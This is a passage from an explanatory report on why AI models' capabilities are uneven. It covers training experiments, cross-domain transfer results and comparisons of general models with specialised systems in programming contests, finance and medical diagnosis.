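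His first tests went well. He asked Fable to turn a small USB keyboard with a few lights into a games console. He could find no public instructions for doing this. Fable read the keyboard's software code, worked out how to control the lights and wrote six games, all at the first attempt.

Mollick then asked Fable for a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time each month. Fable considered 22 ideas and chose a newsletter that would tell equipment sellers about public projects before bidding opened. To write the first issues, it read public agendas from 201 city and county governments. Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, would have been impressed by the same plan from a team of his MBA students. But he stopped before the business opened, partly because he feared it would charge customers for a poor product. The trial therefore shows that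 Fable could plan a business, but it didn't test whether Fable could run one.

Fable's weaknesses were clearest when Mollick asked it for a fun website based on a famously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. Fable researched all 35 major works on the reading list, and Mollick found no major errors in what it wrote. Its first version was accurate but dull, a 15-week course with tests. Its next attempt included a childish game about ringing bells. Fable also confidently explained the rhythm and wording of poems without checking what Auden had said about them. It noticed none of these problems itself, but corrected each one within minutes once Mollick pointed it out.

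Mollick admits that he cannot always tell whether such a failure reflects weak judgement, a difference in taste or his own vague instructions. Any test of work without a single right answer has this problem. In 2023, graders could check whether a consultant had chosen the right brand, but two good editors could disagree about whether a website is dull, and a model that suits one might disappoint the other. As plain mistakes become rarer, a trial's result will depend more on who does the grading.

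Mollick's account is one expert's impression of one model, without a scoring rule or a comparison with its rivals, but it agrees with Epoch's finding that models do worse on tasks that call for judgement. The evidence is stronger for the narrower claim that models are poor critics of their own work. Mollick saw this with Fable, Epoch found that models preferred their own output to better work by people, and the testers of the freelance projects needed a separate critic to get the best results.

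### Whether one model leads on real work

Claude Fable 5.2 did best in both Epoch's November test and the freelance projects. This makes it the strongest candidate for a general-purpose worker in these trials, but it does not show that Fable is better at every kind of work. Anthropic's comparison on the freelance projects used GPT-6 Astra rather than the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, which narrowly beat Fable on GDPx.

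The published completion rates, 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for GPT-6 Astra, also don't show whether the models completed the same projects. Fable completed 99 of the 240 projects and Astra about 50. If Fable completed every project that Astra did, a client would gain nothing in quality by using Astra on any of them. If half of Astra's successes were projects that Fable failed, the two models together would complete 124, or about 52%, so Astra would still be worth having despite its lower rate.

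## Why training produces uneven capability

Training makes a model good at what its data and rewards cover. Other skills improve only as far as that training carries over to them. Experiments on small models show this and suggest that much of the unevenness comes from developers' choices about what to train on. Limits in a model's memory and perception add gaps that more data alone may not close. No mathematical theorem prevents one model from being best at every task people care about.

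### Gaps in the training data

Learning by imitation does little to teach a model to handle situations that almost never appear in its data. Bhatia (2026) demonstrated this in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities* by training a small language model on the 15-puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid until they are in order.

Bhatia invented a language of 17 symbols: one for each tile, one for the empty square and a full stop to mark a solved puzzle. Each sentence lists the starting board and then the tile that moves at each step. A conventional program solved a million randomly scrambled boards, and the model learned to predict the next symbol in the resulting sentences. It then solved 99.9% of new random boards, and on 2,996 of 3,000 it made exactly the same moves as the program. There are over ten trillion possible boards, so it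 can't have memorised the answers.

Yet the model failed on a board that was one move from being solved, and on another that was already solved, where it only had to write the full stop. It gave its first wrong moves a probability of over 97%, so its confidence did not reveal the errors.

This happens because random boards are hardly ever easy. Only about one in three million takes 20 moves or fewer, so a million random boards would most likely include none. The model had seen nearly solved boards at the end of every solution, but always after a long list of moves and never as the starting board. It had learned to continue one kind of sequence, which works for almost every random board but fails when the starting board is nearly solved, the case a child would find easiest.

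Adding easy boards to the training data would be an obvious remedy here. The same remedy is harder to apply to a frontier model, because nobody can list all the situations missing from its data.

### A network that learns only what its task needs

People who have mastered a hard task can usually do the simpler tasks it depends on. In *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, Tsiokos (2026) used an invented game with two layers to test whether the same is true of small neural networks.

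In each round of the game, the network receives a board with four masses placed in five slots and has to predict the chances for the next board. The first layer of the game is adding up the masses in each slot. In the basic version, the network never receives these totals. The second layer uses only the total in slot 1. A high total switches a hidden mode on, a low total switches it off, and a medium total leaves it unchanged. When the mode is off, the next board has a 50% chance of a low total in slot 1 and a 25% chance of a high one. When the mode is on, those chances are reversed.

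Tsiokos then trained a simple classifier to read the totals from the network's internal state. The classifier could read the slot 1 total on 26–37% of boards before the network was trained and on 97–98% afterwards. For the other four slots, the figure fell from 24–37% to 5–10%, although part of that drop comes from how the classifier was weighted. In another version of the game, where all five totals mattered, the classifier could read all five on 88–95% of boards. The networks seem to have learned the parts of the arithmetic that their task required and little else.

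The networks were unreliable even on the part that mattered. Their average error was tiny, but on specially constructed sequences of boards, their worst predictions were about as wrong as if they had confused the two modes. In a later set of three runs, 433 of the 473 boards the networks misread had a slot 1 total right next to a cutoff between low, medium and high, although fewer than 4% of all possible boards do.

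A network could calculate the totals without using them. Tsiokos trained some networks to give the totals as a separate output, and they often got the total right while still making the wrong prediction. Feeding that output into the prediction cut the number of misread boards from 331–725 per run to 39–117.

The networks also lost the arithmetic easily. Tsiokos took networks that calculated every total correctly and gave them one more training step, aimed only at improving the prediction. After a step with a standard training method, the networks got between 5 and 518 of 1,555 test cases right. When Tsiokos blocked the prediction training from changing the arithmetic, they still got all 1,555 right.

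### What small systems can show about frontier models

These experiments show that ordinary training can produce an excellent average alongside strange failures. The researchers knew the correct answer for every possible input, which nobody does for a frontier model, so they could also locate the failures and test explanations for them.

The experiments cannot show how much of a frontier model's unevenness has the same causes. Tsiokos's networks had only about 40,000 weights and all learned versions of one game, and some of their failures remain unexplained. Bhatia's model was trained only on puzzle solutions. A frontier model's training data probably includes text about the 15-puzzle, and the model can reason before it moves or write a program to solve the puzzle, so it may have no trouble with an easy board. The result most likely to apply to frontier models is that a high score on typical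 cases is weak evidence of performance on rare ones, even when the rare ones look easier.

### Rewards that need a checkable answer

Reinforcement learning is easiest when a program, called a verifier, can mark the model's answers right or wrong. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists mathematics, code, formal logic, factual questions and games as domains where this works. No comparable program can mark a wedding speech or career advice, so developers instead use a reward model, trained to predict which answers people prefer.

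In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) measured how the grader affects a model's capability profile. They trained copies of one small model with the same algorithm, on 5,000 prompts each, and varied only the type of prompt and the grader. The conversation score in the table is the percentage of open-ended requests on which another AI model rated the model's answer above a standard answer.

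| Training | Mathematics | Coding | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics, verifier | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
| Questions from many subjects, verifier | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 |
| Mathematics and conversation, reward model | 78.6 | 81.1 | 54.0 |
| Conversation, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 |

Training with a verifier improved conversation but left it far below the level reached with a reward model. Using more checkable questions did not help. A model that other researchers had trained on 46 times as many scored 30.3. This is good evidence that rewarding only checkable answers makes a model uneven. An AI judge may share some of the reward model's biases, but the gap remained on a second conversation test after Yin and colleagues adjusted for length and formatting.

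The last row is more surprising, since training on conversation improved mathematics and coding almost as much as training on mathematics did. Developers can therefore improve reasoning without making conversation worse. They often combine verifiers with reward models already, so this cause is probably weaker in frontier models than in a model trained on mathematics alone. It is likely to last longest in work where people disagree about what is good.

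### Does training in mathematics improve other skills?

If practice in mathematics improved everything else equally, it would not matter that mathematics is easier to grade. Results from 2025 and 2026 differ on how much training on mathematics improves other skills. The table below shows the change in percentage points after reinforcement learning on mathematics alone. It adds results from *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) and *Consolidating RLVR Capabilities Across Domains* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026). All the starting models are from Qwen, Alibaba's family of open-weight models, but the coding tests differ.

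| Study | Starting model | Coding | Graduate-level science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Base | +24.4 | 0.0 |
| Huan and colleagues | Qwen3-14B-Base | +10.9 | +15.1 |
| Wu and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | +1.0 | +4.6 |
| Wu and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | +0.2 | +6.4 |

The starting model probably explains much of the difference in coding. The two "Base" models had only been through pre-training, so any reinforcement learning could teach them generally useful habits, such as working in steps and giving a clear final answer. Wu and colleagues began with models that already had those habits. A nearly finished frontier model probably has them too, so adding mathematics training to it should bring smaller benefits on other tasks.

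Some of the largest reported gains may come from learning how to present an answer. In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics, science, logic or puzzles, and each kind of training raised its mathematics score by 18 to 26 points. Yin and colleagues trained the same model on mathematics and gained only 8 points on the same benchmark. The untrained model scored about 41% in the first study and 72% in the second, so much of the larger gain probably depends on how the researchers ran the test. In Yang and colleagues' science test, the untrained model scored about 10% on four-option multiple-choice questions, below the 25% expected from guessing.

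*Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) reports that its untrained model scored 13% on the same mathematics benchmark, largely because it did not put its answers in the expected form. Imitating worked examples raised the score to 55%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 65%.

Other studies found broad transfer in settings where that explanation seems less likely. In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026), researchers trained a model only on logic-style puzzles, through imitation and reinforcement learning. The share of very hard mathematics problems it solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 16% to 36%. *REASONING GYM* (2025) reports that practice on algorithms improved performance by 29% in algebra and 22% in geometry. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), training in one domain improved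 results in another for nine of twelve pairs, and mathematics was the most useful training domain.

Training in one domain can also fail to improve performance in others, or make it worse. In *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025), mathematics training raised the average puzzle score from 9% to as much as 24% but made coding worse. In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025), mathematics training improved results on other mathematics tests but helped little outside mathematics, and the largest models got worse at a logic puzzle as training continued.

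Wu and colleagues give the most detailed picture, because they trained a separate copy of the model in each of five domains and tested every copy in all five. For their smaller model, the changes in percentage points were:

| Trained on | Mathematics | Science | Coding | Following instructions | Using tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +5.3 | +4.6 | +1.0 | +0.5 | −0.8 |
| Science | +4.3 | +5.0 | +1.3 | +0.5 | +0.3 |
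| Coding | +3.0 | +0.5 | +4.1 | +0.4 | +1.0 |
| Following instructions | −0.6 | +1.7 | −0.1 | +18.7 | −9.8 |
| Using tools | +1.4 | +1.2 | +0.6 | −0.3 | +8.3 |

Training on mathematics or science raised scores in the other subject almost as much as in its own. The model got better at following detailed instructions only when it practised doing so. Differences of two or three points in mathematics may be noise, since the copy trained on coding gained 3.0 points on the 2026 competition in the table but lost 1.9 on the 2025 one.

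The training method matters as well as the subject. Huan and colleagues also trained their model to imitate a stronger model's solutions to the same mathematics problems. Its score for following instructions fell from 69% to 42%, whereas after reinforcement learning it was 70%. Imitation changed the probabilities of many words that had nothing to do with the task, while reinforcement learning mostly changed those of logical words such as "but" and "so". A model can therefore become more uneven because of how it learned mathematics, even if the training material was sound.

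### Competition between skills

All of a model's skills use the same weights, so training for one can damage another. The 9.8-point loss in tool use is the clearest example in Wu and colleagues' results. In their larger model, the same training lowered the tool-use score by only 0.9 points, although the two models differ in more than size.

The order of training can also cause damage. Yang and colleagues found that when a model learned science and then mathematics, its science score ended up 12.9 points lower than if it had stopped after science. Learning mathematics first raised the science score by 2.5 points. They also compared orders for three subjects:

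| Training order | Mathematics | Science | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each subject alone, in separate models | 82.8 | 38.3 | 88.1 |
| Science, then mathematics, then logic | 78.2 | 27.0 | 63.8 |
| Logic, then mathematics, then science | 84.0 | 36.7 | 87.3 |
| All three mixed together | 80.4 | 40.0 | 95.4 |

Training on the subjects in one order produced a poor model, but training on the same subjects mixed together produced a model that beat the separate models in two of the three. The poor result therefore came mostly from the training schedule, and the skills could coexist in one set of weights.

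Mixing doesn't always work this well. *RM-OPD* (2026) describes a "seesaw effect" in models that grade other models' answers, where reinforcement learning in several domains at once reduced existing skills. Distillation, in which one model learns to imitate others, largely avoided this in that study, but similar trade-offs appeared in other studies. According to *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026), when a model learns from several specialist teachers, its scores move towards those of whichever teacher supplies more of the training. In *Beyond Policy Discrepancy* (2026), distillation improved mathematics and instruction following but made coding worse.

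### Shu and Wei's theory of uneven optimisation

Shu and Wei (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation*, propose that unevenness follows from how training divides a limited number of weight changes between skills. Let g be the gradient, which determines how a training step changes the weights, and let ∇Cᵢ be the direction in which skill i changes fastest. The share of the step that goes to skill i is:

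Eᵢ = |∇Cᵢ · g| / Σⱼ |∇Cⱼ · g|

The dot product is large when the two directions line up and zero when they are unrelated. If its size is 8 for coding, 2 for conversation and 0 for planning, the skills' shares are 80%, 20% and 0%. Shu and Wei prove that if the shares stay concentrated throughout training, the gains must be uneven, apart from small errors. They also prove that, with a fixed amount of training, giving one skill a larger share lowers the gain the theory guarantees for the others.

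Skills can still help each other. In the theory, the cosine of the angle between two skills' directions is positive when training one helps the other and negative when it harms the other. Wu and colleagues' results partly fit this idea. They compared the weight changes from training in each domain and found a cosine of 0.02 to 0.05 for mathematics and science, but at most 0.002 in magnitude for any pair involving instructions or tools. Domains whose weight changes were better aligned also tended to help each other more.

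The main theorems rest on strong assumptions. For example, they assume that no training step harms any of the skills under study, which excludes losses like the one in tool use. They also assume that all skills respond within the same limits to a given share of training. The theory defines jaggedness as the spread in how much skills improved, so a model that gained ten points in everything would have no jaggedness, even if it started with huge gaps between skills.

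Nobody has tested the theory on a frontier model. If the theory is right, the shares early in training will predict later unevenness better than the model's size does, and a larger model with the same narrow objective will still be uneven. Outsiders can't check this because they would need measurements from a company's training run.

### Developers' priorities

Companies decide which skills to train, and they have commercial reasons to favour some over others. Wu and colleagues' experiment shows the effect of giving a skill only part of the training. When they trained one model on all five domains together, instruction following made up 19% of the data, and training on the other domains did not improve it. The smaller model gained 9.5 points on instruction following, about half the 18.7 points gained by a copy trained only on that skill. A company that gives customer service a small share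 of its training would probably see a similar shortfall, unless related training made up for it.

There is only indirect evidence that training priorities explain the differences between rival companies' models. Anthropic's focus on coding agents is consistent with Claude's strength in software, but companies rarely publish how they divide their training, so we can't tell whether a weak skill was a low priority or hard to teach. A company's priorities also don't determine the form of its products, since it can sell domain training as a specialised system or put it into its general model.

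### Limits of memory and perception

Some tasks require a model to keep track of information over many steps. To multiply two long numbers, for example, it must remember partial results until it can add them up. UChicago News' *Why can't powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?* reports that standard fine-tuning fails to teach this, partly because a model is unlikely to have seen any particular long calculation before. *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (2025) tested GPT-5 and three other models on a three-by-three version of Bhatia's puzzle without letting them run code. The models often lost track of the board and made illegal moves.

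Those models are over a year old, and software can work around much of the problem. On ARC-AGI-3, for example, a scaffold preserved GPT-6 Astra's reasoning. Permanent learning from experience is harder to add from outside the model. The Decoder reported that Oriol Vinyals, who helps lead Google's Gemini programme, said models still lacked the ability to learn from experience. The recent gains in learning from practice depend on notes and summaries.

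The evidence on perception is thinner. In an informal trial described in a blog post, August (2026) found that the models of July 2026 were extremely bad at jigsaw puzzles. The trial did not establish why. The models might see the pieces poorly, reason badly about space, or lack a good way to move the pieces.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

People sometimes cite the no-free-lunch theorem as proof that no AI can be best at everything. As *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) states it, no algorithm outperforms any other when results are averaged equally over all possible problems of a given type.

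Suppose a hidden rule labels each of four objects "yes" or "no", and a learner sees three of the labels and must predict the fourth. There are 16 possible rules. Whatever the first three labels are, exactly two rules fit them, one with "yes" for the fourth object and one with "no". If all 16 rules are equally likely, every way of predicting the fourth label is right half the time.

The theorem is correct, but almost all the problems it averages over are unlike any that people want solved. With 20 objects there are 1,048,576 possible rules. Only 1,023 descriptions are shorter than ten binary digits, so fewer than 0.1% of the rules can be described that briefly. Most of the rest are lists of labels with no pattern that anyone could use to predict the next label.

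Real problems have patterns. Medicine, for example, works because similar patients often respond to a drug in similar ways. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls the assumption behind the no free lunch theorem "misguided" for real situations, because the world is full of structure that a learner can use. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that real problems share much of their structure, and that neural networks are well suited to it. If so, one method can beat another on all real problems, though it will do worse on patternless problems that nobody needs to solve.

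*Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (2020) covers a stricter version that does not depend on an average: every learner fails at some task that another learner can do. For any program that predicts a sequence of 0s and 1s, we can define a sequence in which each digit is the opposite of what the program predicts. The program is always wrong on that sequence, while a second program that copies the first and reverses its answers is always right. So no model can be the best at every conceivable task. But the theorem does not show that any of these failures will occur in law, medicine or programming.

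The AI researchers Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis argued publicly about this in December 2025. According to The Decoder, LeCun had dismissed the idea of general intelligence, and Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing it with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that the theorem limits any finite system in practice. A limited system may have to give up some tasks, but these can be tasks that don't matter.

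### What more scale or broader training could change

Larger models seem to suffer less from competition between skills. *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026) reports that combining the weights of several specialists into one model kept 99.0% of their gains at 8 billion weights, compared with 87.3% at 1.7 billion. The training method in *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) kept every skill at 98.9% or more of its specialist's level. Wu and colleagues' larger jointly trained model averaged 54.6, slightly above the 53.8 of five specialists each tested in its own domain. These models are far smaller than frontier models and learned only a handful of skills, but the results give no sign of a fixed limit that forces a company to choose between mathematics and coding.

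Broader training should also fill gaps that developers know about, and better reward models should help with skills that no program can check. Models will still behave unexpectedly in rare situations, because each new set of examples leaves others out. Making models larger won't by itself change commercial priorities, since a company can spend a bigger budget on the same few skills. Overcoming limits of memory and perception will probably depend more on new designs and better scaffolds than on the amount of training data.

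Most frontier models probably share the limits of memory and perception, which make them uneven compared with people but give customers little reason to prefer one over another. Differences in data, rewards and priorities are more likely to give rival models different strengths, which could prevent any one model from being best at everything.

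## General models against specialised systems

General models have overtaken many specialised systems, sometimes within months. The specialised systems that last are mostly cheaper or faster rather than more accurate, or are themselves general models following a carefully designed procedure. Few published comparisons are entirely fair, because the two sides usually differ in age, size or number of attempts.

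Researchers can compare a specialised system with the general model it was built from, which shows what the specialisation added. They can also compare it with the best general model of the same date, which shows whether a customer has any reason to use it. A system can easily beat the model it came from and still perform worse than a newer general model.

### Early contests in finance and medicine

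In March 2023, the financial data company Bloomberg announced BloombergGPT, a language model with 50 billion weights trained on a mixture of financial and general text. OpenAI had released GPT-4 about two weeks earlier. When researchers compared them, GPT-4 did better on most financial tasks, including questions that required arithmetic on figures from company reports. BloombergGPT was slightly better at identifying the names of people, places and companies. GPT-4 had almost certainly cost far more to train, so the comparison is weak evidence about which method uses a training budget better. A bank choosing between the two models would still have had good reason to prefer GPT-4.

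Google trained its general model PaLM 2 further on medical questions to make Med-PaLM 2, which scored 86.5% on questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Later in 2023, a Microsoft team led by Harsha Nori got 90.2% on the same questions from GPT-4, without training it further on medicine. For each question, the team's software showed GPT-4 similar questions with worked answers. It then asked for step-by-step reasoning several times, shuffling the answer options each time, and took the most common answer.

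GPT-4 was already available when Google published Med-PaLM 2's 86.5% score in May 2023, and it beat that score after people learned to use it better. Part of its lead came from using more computation per answer, since it had several attempts at each question.

### Small models trained for programming contests

Recent comparisons of tuned and general models are easiest to follow in competitive programming, where answers are either right or wrong. The main contest for school students, the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), sets six problems worth up to 100 points each. It gives partial credit for solving easier versions of a problem and allows 50 submissions per problem.

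In *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) trained two of Nvidia's general models for coding contests. Nano has 30 billion weights and Ultra has 550 billion, although each model uses only a tenth of its weights at a time. The researchers collected 22,000 contest problems and had another general model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, write worked solutions for Nano and Ultra to imitate. They then gave Nano a round of reinforcement learning, rewarding it only if its program passed every test.

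The table shows each model's percentage score with one attempt per problem on the IOI, the ICPC (a university contest) and LiveCodeBench Pro (a large collection of contest problems). The "CC" models are the ones trained for contests.

| Model | IOI 2025 | ICPC 2025 | LiveCodeBench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano | 21.7 | 16.9 | 17.6 |
| Nano-CC | 48.5 | 51.0 | 71.6 |
| Ultra | 45.5 | 54.0 | 72.6 |
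| Ultra-CC | 50.7 | 57.4 | 74.5 |
| GLM 5.2 | 66.0 | 65.7 | 83.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 56.8 | 69.6 | 78.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 55.3 | 65.8 | 69.5 |

Both tuned models beat the models they came from on all three tests. Tuning also brought Nano roughly level with the untuned Ultra, which is 18 times its size, so tuning could save a lot of money for someone who only needs contest programs. But the best general model in each column beat both tuned models by at least nine points. The tuned models also did worse than DeepSeek-V4-Flash, whose solutions they had imitated, on two of the three tests.

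The researchers ran every model with the same software and removed the test problems from their training data, but they didn't try to match the models' size or cost. All the general models were open-weight, and including closed frontier models would probably have widened the gap.

Ultra gained at most 5.2 points on any test from tuning, while Nano gained as many as 54. One likely reason is that Ultra already had most of the skills that the extra training taught. If so, specialised training will add less and less as general models improve, at least in subjects their developers already train them on.

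### Microsoft's models for office software and programming

Microsoft has made a more commercial case for tuned models, in which the specialist only has to match a general model and cost less. At its developer conference in June 2026, the company described a small model trained to work in Excel. Microsoft AI's *Microsoft Build 2026* (2026) reports that this model was comparable to GPT-5.4 and up to ten times more efficient. By 23 July, it was level with the newer GPT-5.6 on the most common tasks in live use, according to Microsoft AI's *Hill-Climbing MAI models for GitHub Copilot and Excel* (2026).

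These are a company's claims about its own product, and the words "most common tasks" allow for a sizeable gap on other tasks. Suppose the common tasks make up 80% of requests and the two models do equally well on them. If GPT-5.6 succeeded on 70% of the remaining requests and the Excel model on 40%, the Excel model's overall success rate would be six percentage points lower. Someone who mainly needs help with unusual spreadsheets would notice a much bigger difference.

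The Excel model started from MAI-Code-1-Flash, a small programming model that Microsoft had trained for its coding assistant, GitHub Copilot. *Optimizing the frontier performance curve* (Suleyman, 2026), by the head of Microsoft AI, reports that programmers accepted 10% more code from MAI-Code-1-Flash than from GPT-5.4 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and that it used 10% fewer tokens (words or pieces of words). Both rivals are small, cheap general models, so the result doesn't show that the specialist was better than a flagship model.

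Its advantage was also short-lived. Microsoft introduced the model in June, and by August the cheap Chinese models GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna had surpassed it, according to CentrumXP (2026), a Polish technology site. Microsoft responded with a new version that cost a quarter as much and could read images, and announced that it would withdraw the old one in September.

### Models that choose instead of writing

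Some specialised models are cheap because they don't write text. A decision model picks from a fixed list of options and gives a probability for each, while a general language model has to write its answers out. Artificial Analysis gives the example of a message from a customer whose payments have failed for three days. In one step, a decision model can determine which team should handle the message, whether it is urgent and how upset the customer is.

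Providers charge only for the text a decision model reads, but for a language model they also charge for the text it writes. Suppose a message is 1,000 tokens long and written tokens cost five times as much as read ones. A language model that writes 200 tokens will cost twice as much as a decision model with the same reading price. If it also reasons for 3,000 tokens before answering, it will cost 17 times as much as the decision model.

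The probabilities make it possible to test whether a model knows when it might be wrong. Artificial Analysis scores each answer as:

score = 50 × (1 + c − (p − c)²)

Here p is the probability the model gave its chosen answer, and c is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. A right answer given with 90% confidence scores 99.5, and a wrong one scores 9.5. At 60% confidence, the scores are 92 and 32. A model that is often wrong can therefore lose fewer points by having low confidence in its wrong answers, and a company can pass low-confidence cases to a person or a stronger model.

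Half of the index built on this kind of scoring covers knowledge, difficult reasoning and other skills beyond sorting documents. One test checks whether the model gives the same answer after someone rewords the question or reorders the options. This check is sensible because a small model trained to sort customer messages might have learned shortcuts that fail when the wording changes.

### A hand-built contest strategy against a newer model

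A specialised scaffold leaves the model's weights unchanged and adds a procedure for using them. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (OpenAI, 2025) compares the two approaches. For the 2024 IOI, OpenAI trained its general model o1 further on programming and gave it a hand-built strategy. The resulting system, o1-ioi, had both specialised weights and a specialised scaffold.

The scaffold worked in five steps:

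1. Split each problem into its subtasks, the easier versions that earn partial credit.
2. Generate 10,000 programs for each subtask.
3. Run the programs on 256 invented inputs, and group together those that give identical outputs.
4. Rank the groups, using a trained scoring model and penalties for failed tests.
5. Submit up to 50 programs for each problem, taking the subtasks in turn and starting with the hardest.

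In the live contest, o1-ioi scored 213 out of 600, about the middle of the human field. Choosing 50 of its programs at random would have scored 156 on average, so the selection strategy added 57 points. With 10,000 submissions per problem instead of 50, the system would have scored 362, just enough for a gold medal, because it had often written a good program but failed to select it.

OpenAI later gave the same problems to o3, its next general reasoning model, again with 50 submissions. The model generated about 1,000 programs for each problem, and the researchers submitted the 50 on which it had spent the most computation. It scored 395.64 without splitting the problems up or ranking groups of programs.

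Results from Codeforces, a website that runs programming contests and rates the entrants, show how much each improvement was worth:

| System | Codeforces rating |
|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 |
| o1 with more programming training (o1-ioi) | 1807 |
| o1-ioi, rejecting programs that fail the public tests | 2092 |
| o1-ioi with the full strategy | 2214 |
| o3 | 2724 |

The specialised training and strategy together raised o1's rating by 541 points. More than half of that came from the filter for failed tests, which took little expertise to design. Moving from o1 to o3 raised the rating by 1,051 points. This put o3 510 points ahead of the full o1-ioi system, and on this kind of scale a lead of that size means o3 would finish ahead about 95% of the time.

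OpenAI trained o3 with much more computing power than the specialised system, and collected some of o3's training data later. It also tested o3 after the event, although the 2024 problems were newer than the model's training data, and a search of that data found no sign of them. However, o3 generated far fewer programs per problem. The result is good evidence that a new general model can make an older specialised one obsolete, but it doesn't show that general training is a better use of the same money.

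For some problems, o3 wrote a second program that was slow but simple, then checked that its fast program gave the same answers. People had built a version of this check into o1-ioi's scaffold, whereas o3, the newer model, learned to do it through reinforcement learning.

### Contest scaffolds on stronger models

Researchers kept using scaffolds for programming contests after o3. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (October 2025), Samadi, Ficek and colleagues used one to bring gpt-oss-120b, a general open-weight model, to gold-medal level at that year's IOI. The scaffold generated many programs, grouped them by behaviour and ranked the groups, much as o1-ioi's had.

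Ficek and colleagues built a newer scaffold called GenCorrect for their tuned models. In each of five rounds, the model writes up to 200 programs and the scaffold submits ten that differ as much as possible. The scores come back, and the model uses them in the next round. The effects of tuning and of the scaffold on IOI 2025, where a gold medal required 438.3 points, were:

| Model | Before tuning | After tuning | With GenCorrect |
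|---|---|---|---|
| Nano | 130 | 291 | 468 |
| Ultra | 273 | 304 | 502 |

For the larger model, the scaffold added 198 points and the specialised training added 31. Part of the scaffold's effect comes from submitting 50 programs per problem instead of one, but human contestants are also allowed 50. On the IOI, Ultra gained 158 points after the first round, once it had seen its scores. On the university contest, where contestants learn only whether a submission passed or failed, the later rounds added less than one solved problem out of 12. Partial scores seem to help the model much more than pass-or-fail results do.

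At IOI 2026, a version of Ultra prepared for that contest scored 535.4 points, above the best human contestant's 498.27. It had the same time limit, number of submissions and internet restrictions as the students, but it was not an official entrant and the organisers did not supervise it. The researchers ran it before the problems became public, so it could not have memorised the answers.

The specialised system clearly beat people, but its live score was compared only with human results, so this does not show that it beats the best general models. GLM 5.2 scored 66% of the points on IOI 2025 with single attempts. That is about 396 points, well above tuned Ultra's 304, so GLM 5.2 might do even better with a scaffold like GenCorrect.

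GenCorrect is also simpler than the scaffold OpenAI built in 2024. It shows the model the whole problem and lets it choose which subtasks to attempt, so it needs far fewer programs. Parts of a scaffold that make up for a model's poor planning may become unnecessary as models improve, but extra attempts and feedback from a judge can help even a strong model because they give it new information.

### Microsoft's diagnostic system

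Microsoft's MAI-DxO is a specialised scaffold for medical diagnosis. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) described the first version, and a later study appeared in *Science* in October 2026. The researchers tested it on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. A doctor or AI system begins with two or three sentences about the patient, then asks questions and orders tests. A separate language model with access to the full record reveals only what they ask for. The researchers also estimate the cost of the tests and visits.

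In MAI-DxO, a single general model plays five doctors:

- one keeps a list of the three most likely diagnoses;
- one chooses the tests that would best tell them apart;
- one looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis;
- one objects to expensive tests that would add little;
- one checks that the reasoning is consistent and the test names are valid.

*顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that GPT-5 on its own looked for nerve disorders in a patient who kept falling, bruised easily and was losing teeth, and missed the cause. With MAI-DxO, the same model connected the patient's bleeding gums with their stomach surgery and lack of fruit, ordered a vitamin C test and diagnosed scurvy.

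Across all 304 cases, the scaffold made a small difference to accuracy and a large one to cost:

| System | Correct diagnoses | Estimated cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| o3 alone (2025 study) | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| o3 with MAI-DxO | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| GPT-5 alone (2026 study) | 78.9% | $8,409 |
| GPT-5 with MAI-DxO | 83.2% | $5,430 |
| GPT-5 with MAI-DxO and a budget | 80.9% | $2,241 |
| Doctors with reference materials (2026 study) | 36.1% | $4,725 |

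GPT-5 alone would have beaten the doctors by almost 43 percentage points, and MAI-DxO added another four. Most of the advantage therefore came from the general model, as Antipov (2026) points out in the Russian press report *Врачи с позором проиграли GPT-5 в постановке диагнозов*. The doctors were generalists working alone, whereas a hospital would often send such cases to specialists or a team.

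The extra four points amount to about 13 cases. In the 2025 study, the similar gain with o3 was about ten cases, which Nori and colleagues found was not statistically significant. The savings were significant, and large enough to matter in practice. With the budget, MAI-DxO cut GPT-5's estimated test costs by 73% and still got slightly more cases right. Running the model cost only about 15 cents per case in the 2025 study, so the extra computation hardly affects the total.

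Some of MAI-DxO's savings may come from better instructions rather than the five-doctor procedure, so a better prompt might have achieved them without a scaffold. In the 2025 study, the unaided models' instructions told them to ask enough questions and request enough tests to reach a diagnosis but did not mention cost, whereas MAI-DxO had a role devoted to saving money.

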